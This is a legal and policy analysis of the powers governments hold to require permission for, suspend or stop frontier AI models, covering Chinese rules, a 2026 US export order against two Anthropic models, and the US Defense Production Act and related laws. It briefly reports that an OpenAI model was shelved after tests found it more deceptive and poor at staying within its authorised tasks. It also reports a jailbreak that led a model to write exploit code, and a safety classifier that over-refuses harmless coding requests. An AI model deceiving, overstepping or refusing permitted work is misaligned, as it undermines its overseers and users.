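Seven Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms before offering a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this description to public chatbots in general.

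The second step works as an approval in practice, though the rules call it a filing. The company submits its documents and test results to the local office of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The local office can ask for changes before passing the application to the national office. The service cannot lawfully open to the public until the regulator has registered it. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

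The tests mostly concern what a model says. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, discrimination and infringement of commercial rights. At least 90% of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. A model that was very good at hacking could pass if it gave acceptable answers to the test questions.

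China's approval system therefore shows that a government can require permission for a whole category of AI services while its industry continues to release competitive models. It is weaker evidence that such a system would catch the dangers people worry about in frontier models.

China's registration requirement doesn't apply to training as such. Article 2 of the measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. The measures do regulate training data, which must come from lawful sources, and officials can ask a provider to explain where its data came from. The regulator can order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious.

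### Who decides to stop a model

In most cases the developer decides whether to release a model. On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, news came out that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

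OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and judged the results. The decision presumably cost the company money and is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a model it could lawfully sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model", NPR reported.

But no American AI law required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, except perhaps SB 53 if releasing the model would have broken the company's own published framework. None of these laws gave an official the power to make that decision either. California requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so OpenAI didn't have to publish one. The European Commission could have acted only once the model was on the EU market. OpenAI could also keep using the model internally, whereas a drug sponsor that found an unreasonable risk in its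 product would have to end the trials.

It could also decide when to try again, because no law required it to get an official's agreement first. In mid-November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The table sets out what each measure allows as of December 2026, leaving aside export controls and other laws not written for AI.

| Measure | Permission needed? | Reports required? | What can an official stop? |
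|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 and framework | No | No, access is voluntary | Nothing |
| White House accord | No | Only to the company's board | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | No | Incidents within 15 days or 24 hours; summaries of internal-use risks | Nothing, but the state can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Incidents within 72 hours | Nothing, but the state can seek penalties |
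| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Notice within two weeks of the compute threshold; serious incidents | Continued sale in the EU, but not the release itself |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, before public release | Security assessment; illegal content | Public release and continued service |

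## How did the US government take two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed an export licence before it could give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The export controls lasted 18 days.

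### The request in the spring

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in early April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic did not release it to the public because hackers could exploit it, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Selected organisations could use it to repair their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing.

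By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan, and mentions concerns about security and computing capacity. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks with the government about adding organisations were continuing (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

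The White House seems to have had no legal means of enforcing its objection. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations in early June. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then. They also worried that some of the partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, were too close to China.

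### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking, and anyone could use it. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

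Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. The government acted within about a day, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

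Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. It required the company to get a licence "until further notice" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any foreign person, according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

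For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Americans could therefore have kept using both models, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute points out that users are not asked for their nationality when they register and that a cheap commercial service can disguise their location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

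By midnight, Anthropic had disabled both models for all users and left its older ones running. Lutnick had not explicitly ordered a worldwide shutdown, but the company probably could not have complied any other way on that timetable.

### The disputed flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account in a post on X the next day. He said officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export controls as a reluctant last resort. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited an unnamed source for a second motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this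 suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow, leading Fable 5 to identify some software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. It reported that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing models over flaws of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

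Anthropic's account is more detailed than the government's, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic had also spent two months publicly warning how dangerous Mythos could be. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company had in effect written the government's legal case.

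The government and Anthropic were already in a separate dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the shutdown. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. If Anthropic's tests were right, that is hard to explain on security grounds alone.

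### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list of approved organisations included more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed blocked (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

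He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models; and
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. But the classifier refuses harmless coding requests more often than before. The company also promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.

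Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, the exact terms of which are not public. Anthropic has since released successors to both models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available and Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

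### Two legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a public list of controlled items. Fable and Mythos were not on the list. A Biden administration rule had added the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

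Lutnick instead used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and Commerce does not have to publish the letter or consult anyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before a wider public rule. Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

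The first provision Lutnick cited is section 744.22 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea.

Lutnick applied a rule about those countries to every foreigner. The government could argue that a user in Toronto might pass answers on to Beijing, but the letter did not cover users in Texas, who might do the same. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide reach unprecedented.

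The second provision, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly allows Commerce to impose them by "informing a person that a license is required for export". But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that must include a public comment period.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed that process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it. The models had been public for only three days when the letter arrived, so there had been no time for a comment period on those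 specific models. Commerce would have to show that it had earlier identified a broader technology that includes them.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both grounds depend on Anthropic exporting something. When a user in France sends Fable a question, the model runs on a server and sends back text. The user never receives the weights or any source code.

To cover foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the concept of a "deemed export." Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled chip designs to an engineer from India in California legally counts as exporting them to India. It is unclear whether someone who only types questions into a model has received a "release" of its technology.

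Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be treating as the export:

| Possible export | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | Users never receive them, so the control would mainly affect foreign employees |
| The model's answers | Some might be information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking tools | The letter named the models and did not identify any such items |
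| Access to the running model | It would cover every foreign user | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

He calls the authority "plausible", but he wrote that on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He also had doubts about remote access. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which suggests lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. BIS had also told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. All three opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

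*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written after the text came out, is more sceptical, calling it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

According to the essay, Commerce would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Skilled programmers can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version is not a deemed export. If that risk doesn't create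 an export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should.

Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument seems weaker to me than the essay suggests, because the company had given the public access to Fable but never a copy of it.

Another exception, the one in American sanctions law for "informational materials" such as books and films, may matter more. Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power on anything this exception covers, so if a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, the second of Lutnick's grounds would fail. The Harvard essay, by contrast, describes the exception as a limit that the export regulations lack.

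### Legion LegalTech v. United States

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5 and sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order exceeded every statute that could authorize it and that the model was exempt as informational material. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, which the fat-cell clinics had tried against the FDA. The same doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February, according to Rasser.

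Vanda had been able to sue the FDA under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 of the same title of the U.S. Code mostly exempts export decisions from that act's rules on procedure and court review. A challenger can still claim that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but can't ordinarily ask a judge to decide whether the order was arbitrary.

Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, quotes Legion's lawyer in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce could send the same letter again, and its legal basis would be as uncertain as in June.

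### The charge of licensing without a statute

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, but limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step". Altman announced it as "bad news" and wrote that the process was not quite the one the company thought best.

The R Street Institute argues that the order against Anthropic was the mandatory preclearance the President had disclaimed on 2 June, "applied with even less process" than the voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress makes a similar charge from the left, but accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to officials having this much discretion in secret. Officials could, for example, allow one political party to use a new model before an election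 and deny it to the other.

"Licensing" describes the pressure on developers fairly accurately, but it is too strong a word for the law. A licensing system requires everyone to ask first, and Anthropic needed no licence before 12 June or after 30 June. Sacks's own account supports the point about pressure. He says that officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, that Anthropic refused, and that the controls followed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take the model down voluntarily.

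### Compared with a clinical hold

In May, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, compared a security review then under study to the FDA's approval of drugs. The order the government used in June was about as fast as a clinical hold but had few of its other features.

| | Clinical hold | Order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | The sponsor needs an IND in effect before the trial | Anthropic needed none until the letter arrived |
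| Published standard | Regulations list the grounds | A test for diversion to military intelligence, with no published standard for AI models |
| Written reasons | The FDA must explain within 30 days | The letter cited the law and a general risk, without details |
| Time limits | The FDA has 30 days to answer a complete response | None; the order applied "until further notice" |
| Conditions for lifting | The sponsor must resolve the issues in the hold letter | The letter set none; the two sides negotiated them in private |
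| Appeal | Reconsideration by the FDA, then a lawsuit | A licence application, which officials presume they will refuse; very limited court review |
| Scope | One or more trials under a sponsor's IND, or part of one | Foreign access to two named models |

Unlike the FDA, Commerce had no exemption to suspend, because the models had not needed prior permission. It had to create a new licence requirement overnight under a law about foreigners and military intelligence, so officials had to describe a faulty safeguard in those terms.

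Some of the contrasts with FDA holds are less damning than they look. The FDA also explains a hold only briefly at first. It then has 30 days to provide a written explanation, and Lutnick withdrew the controls in less time than that. FDA holds have no expiry date either, and those on cell and gene therapies that were later lifted lasted 6.2 months on average, about ten times as long as the controls on Fable.

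But a sponsor whose trial is on hold knows what it has to fix, and the FDA has to respond once the sponsor says it has done so. Anthropic had neither assurance. It got its models back quickly because both sides wanted a settlement, and a smaller company with less access to cabinet secretaries might have waited much longer. The shutdown also cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, while a hold usually affects patients in a trial.

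### Training and other companies' models

The letter restricted exports and transfers of two finished models. It didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using them internally or training a successor. Foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Rozenshtein warned that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. A similar letter about a model still in training might slow its development by excluding foreign employees, but a developer with enough American staff could continue.

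Lutnick's order also covered only two products of one company, not a whole class of models, and any other model that could do the same things stayed online. Commerce could go further, because section 744.22 also lets BIS impose a licence requirement by publishing a notice, which can apply to more than one company. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could define the models of concern by technical features and put them in a temporary category on its control list. That would be more like the FDA's class-wide hold of 2003.

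It would still be a control on foreigners. The June letter took both models offline for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that had already checked its users' nationality could comply with a future letter by blocking foreign users and keep the model online for everyone else.

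## Could any other existing power stop a training run?

No existing statute clearly lets federal officials stop an American company from starting a large training run in its own data centre with American staff, even if the officials think the resulting model will be dangerous. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey from the Institute for Law & AI, examined about a dozen legal powers that the government might adapt to license AI development and concluded, in short, that they could not be used that way.

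Stopping one training run requires less legal power than operating a licensing system, so some of these laws might still work in an emergency. The table applies two tests to the main candidates.

| Power | Could it lawfully stop one domestic run tomorrow? | Could it stop every run of a kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, if the government needed the computers for defence work | Doubtful, and no court has ruled on it |
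| Emergency economic powers | Not without a foreign party to the transaction | No |
| Export controls on chips and cloud computing | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Only with a court order, for harm to consumers | No, it proceeds company by company |
| Copyright and weapons laws | Only with a court order, on narrow grounds | No |
| Data protection law (EU, Brazil) | Only the use of personal data | Only through separate orders |
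| Electricity, land and building permits | Only in a power shortage or for a breach of a permit | They can block new data centres, whatever their use |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for national defence. It has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a critical brief from the free-market Mercatus Center, lists energy production, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure among the additions.

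Title I of the act gives the government two main powers over companies. The priorities power lets it move its contracts to the front of a company's queue, which defence agencies do routinely. The allocation power lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence.

Neither provision mentions stopping anything. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or issue priority orders that require other companies to put different work first. Priority orders would take effect faster, because a company about to start training already has its chips. Officials might use them to claim so much of a data centre's computing time that none was left for the training run.

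Officials who used the Defense Production Act to order computing time from an AI company would need real defence work for the computers to do, or a judge could see the order as a pretext. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also points to a regulation that normally lets a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. An AI company that sells access to its models but doesn't rent out its computers could rely on that rule, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

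The government has used powers like these to stop an industry before. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, to free miners and equipment for metals the war effort needed. It acted under the Second War Powers Act, which Mehra identifies as a model for Title I. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

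In both cases the government wanted scarce resources for a more urgent use. Officials who wanted to pause AI would want to keep anyone from training with the chips, not to use the chips for something else, and the act is poorly suited to that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must also find a material "scarce and critical" and show that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. Advanced chips may well be scarce, but the danger posed by a model doesn't make them scarcer.

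### Reporting, threats and agreements

The act's only formal use on frontier AI was to collect information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to make developers report on the training of their most powerful models, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The government learned about some training runs while they were under way, much as the FDA learns about trials from its files. But the order gave officials no power to stop a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

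Critics thought even the reporting requirement went too far. Mehra argues that the President can demand information under the act only for the act's own purposes, mainly the supply of goods and services for defence, and that AI was not in short supply. The Institute for Law & AI considers the public objections to the order "legally dubious", because the act's provision on collecting information is very broad. It accepts that continuous reporting was unusual, since earlier surveys under the act had covered an industry at a single point in time. No court settled the dispute before the order was revoked.

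An order to stop training would need much more legal support than a demand for reports. In *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, Rinehart (2024) found no clear provision in the act or in the President's emergency powers for stopping an AI system built in the United States, and thought Congress would probably have to write one.

The Trump administration has threatened to use the act for the opposite purpose. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to give the military unfettered access to its model. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he would otherwise either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the act to make it adapt the model to the military's needs. Anthropic refused, and the government chose the supply-chain designation, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

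Rozenshtein points out that such a threat can work if the company believes it, even without a court ruling. Anthropic did not give in, so the tactic is not reliable. A threat meant to force a pause might work better on a company that was already worried about its own model.

The government could also use its contracts with AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts would probably let the President put AI safety conditions in federal contracts, including conditions on how a contractor trains its models. A company could avoid these conditions by giving up federal work, and changing contracts would take far longer than a day.

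The act's most useful provision for halting a whole class of models may be Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements. Competitors that agree to stop or slow training risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that restrict competition. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under a voluntary agreement approved by the President. The Institute for Law & AI mentions agreements to pause or pace increases in the size of training runs. Such an agreement could have coordinated the separate pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026, but it could not bind a company that declined to sign.

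Most of the act's other powers are due to expire on 11 December 2026. A stopgap provision in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the deadline from 30 September. These powers have lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but narrow Title I. The President could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also limit control over the general civilian distribution of a material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If the bill became law, a President would have to declare an emergency over AI before trying to ration chips.

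For now, the administration mainly uses the act to increase production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve a foreign country or national. An American company that trains a model on its own computers may have foreign investors, foreign staff and chips made in Taiwan. The President might be able to restrict each of these foreign ties, but the training run itself is not one of them. Blocking chip imports, for example, would leave the installed chips working.

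The act also exempts "informational materials", an exception Legion raised against the June export order. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights. Even on the government's preferred reading, the statute would support conditions on selling an American model abroad or a foreign one in the United States.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a power to shut down data centres. In a war or national emergency, it lets the President shut down or take over devices that emit radio waves and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added this wording in 1951 to stop enemy aircraft from navigating by American transmitters. Computers also emit radio waves, and the Institute for Law & AI says the definition could arguably cover most of the machines used to build AI. The institute adds that no President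 has used the provision and that courts might well reject this reading.

A President who seized a data centre without authority from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952 President Truman took control of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government's lawyers had dismissed that power as too cumbersome. Congress let the power expire in 1953.

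### Chips and cloud computing

The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules quickly when it wanted to. After Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions that fell just outside the limits, the department restricted those too. But a company that buys chips in the United States and uses them there needs no licence, because it exports nothing. Export controls could delay an American company that planned to train a model in an overseas data centre if the chips needed a licence for that country.

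Cloud computing lets a foreign company train a model on American chips without importing any. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers check who their foreign customers were and report those training powerful models that hackers could misuse. The rule rested on the 1977 emergency act, so it had to concern foreigners and would not cover an American customer renting the same machines for the same purpose. Controls on access to a finished model, like those of June 2026, also leave American staff free to train the next one.

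### Why courts distrust new uses of old statutes

A lawyer defending a pause under any of these laws would face the major questions doctrine, which the fat-cell clinics and Legion both invoked. Where the doctrine applies, a plausible reading of a statute's general words is not enough to establish an agency's power. To decide whether it applies, judges consider the economic and political stakes and whether the power the agency claims has an unusual history or breadth.

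The FDA lost one of the cases behind the doctrine, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). According to the Court's opinion, the agency had expressly disavowed any power over tobacco since its creation, then claimed that power in 1996, reasoning that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. This was a defensible reading of the drug statute, which covers products intended to affect the structure or function of the body.

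The Court rejected the FDA's claim of authority over tobacco by five votes to four. The FDA had found tobacco extremely dangerous, so drug law would have forced it to ban cigarettes, but Congress had passed several laws that assumed people could keep buying them. The Court's summary appeals to common sense about how Congress would delegate "a policy decision of such economic and political magnitude" (U.S. Supreme Court). Congress gave the FDA explicit power over tobacco in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

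Gene therapy was also new when the FDA claimed power over it in 1993, but the agency had never said it lacked that power. It could approve a gene therapy that worked, so applying drug law did not mean abolishing the field. A pause on AI training under the Defense Production Act would be more like the tobacco case. No President has used the act that way, the industry is enormous, and Congress is considering its own bills. Challengers could quote the White House's June 2026 statement that overseeing all new models would be government overreach, just as the tobacco companies quoted the FDA's earlier denials that it had power over tobacco.

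The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the 1977 emergency act, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of goods. The Court ruled six to three that this power did not include tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Those words cannot bear such weight" (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog, 2026).

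Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that used the major questions doctrine (The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026)). The other three justices in the majority reached the same result without it. Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" and that the doctrine still applies when foreign affairs are involved (Reason (2026)).

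That weakens a suggestion Mehra made a year earlier. She thought judges would defer more to an order making AI companies disclose security flaws if the President presented it as a defence against foreign adversaries. They still might, because only three justices signed the passage on foreign affairs. But the tariff case shows that a President who relied on an old emergency law to stop training could lose either under the doctrine or on an ordinary reading of the statute.

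The Defense Production Act is a better starting point than the tariff statute, because Congress plainly meant it to let the President give orders to industry. Rozenshtein makes this point but thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond buying existing products ahead of other customers. A judge might not see a major question in a short order that displaced one company's training run, but almost certainly would in an order that stopped every run above a certain size. The law therefore offers least support for the kind of halt the FDA imposed in 2003.

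An unlawful order can stay in force while courts review it. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs remained until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A pause on training might likewise last for months. But Rozenshtein notes that a company resisting an order under the Defense Production Act could ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days.

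### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies destroy AI models. Everalbum, a photo storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and misled some of them about it. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures. In 2022, the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

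Deletion orders stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it had no right to use. They do not address what the model can do, and the company may immediately train a replacement on lawful data, so an order could lead to more training.

The FTC's power is wider than these cases. It can act against unfair practices, meaning those likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that releasing a model without reasonable safety practices might qualify. Training is a harder case because no consumer has used the model yet. The FTC could ask a federal court for an injunction against a company about to break the law, but it would have to persuade a judge that the training run met this test, and then bring a new case against the next developer.

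The FTC also seems unlikely to try to stop a training run. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to the administration's plan for promoting AI.

Private parties can also ask courts for injunctions. The Institute for Law & AI imagined a court forbidding OpenAI to train on copyrighted works, which could have briefly halted large training runs if the ruling had extended to its competitors. The largest settlement so far had no such effect. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the author's consent.

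Some weapons laws do concern danger. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and lets the Attorney General seek an injunction before anyone breaks the law. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act also allows injunctions, against people who knowingly help others acquire biological weapons. The government could argue that a sufficiently capable model would reveal restricted nuclear designs or amount to help with a biological weapon. But it would have to show what the developer knew about a model that might not exist yet. The Institute for Law & AI also found no precedent for using the biological weapons act against a technology with harmful and harmless uses. Neither law would cover a model that was dangerous because it could hack or escape control.

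### When data regulators interrupted training

Public authorities outside the United States have used data protection law to interrupt AI training at large companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises the social network X for most purposes across the EU, because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X. The company had been using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok, since 7 May, but had not let users opt out until mid-July.

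On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the European posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made the promise permanent on 4 September, and the regulator ended the case. The halt covered about 12 weeks of posts from one region. xAI could keep training on everything else, and it released Grok-2 on 13 August. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

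Brazil's data protection authority went further and issued its own order. On 2 July 2024 it told Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day the company did not comply. It objected that Meta had not explained the practice properly, had made opting out hard and was using children's data. It lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out form and exclude under-18s' accounts.

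Meta continued developing AI while the Brazilian order was in force, and on 23 July it released Llama 3.1, then its largest model. In Europe, Meta had postponed similar plans in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025.

These two authorities were able to act quickly, without proving that anyone had been hurt, because data protection law resembles the default prohibition in drug law. In the EU, a company may not process personal data unless it has one of the legal grounds listed in the General Data Protection Regulation, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people concerned. A company without such a ground is breaking the law even before a regulator acts.

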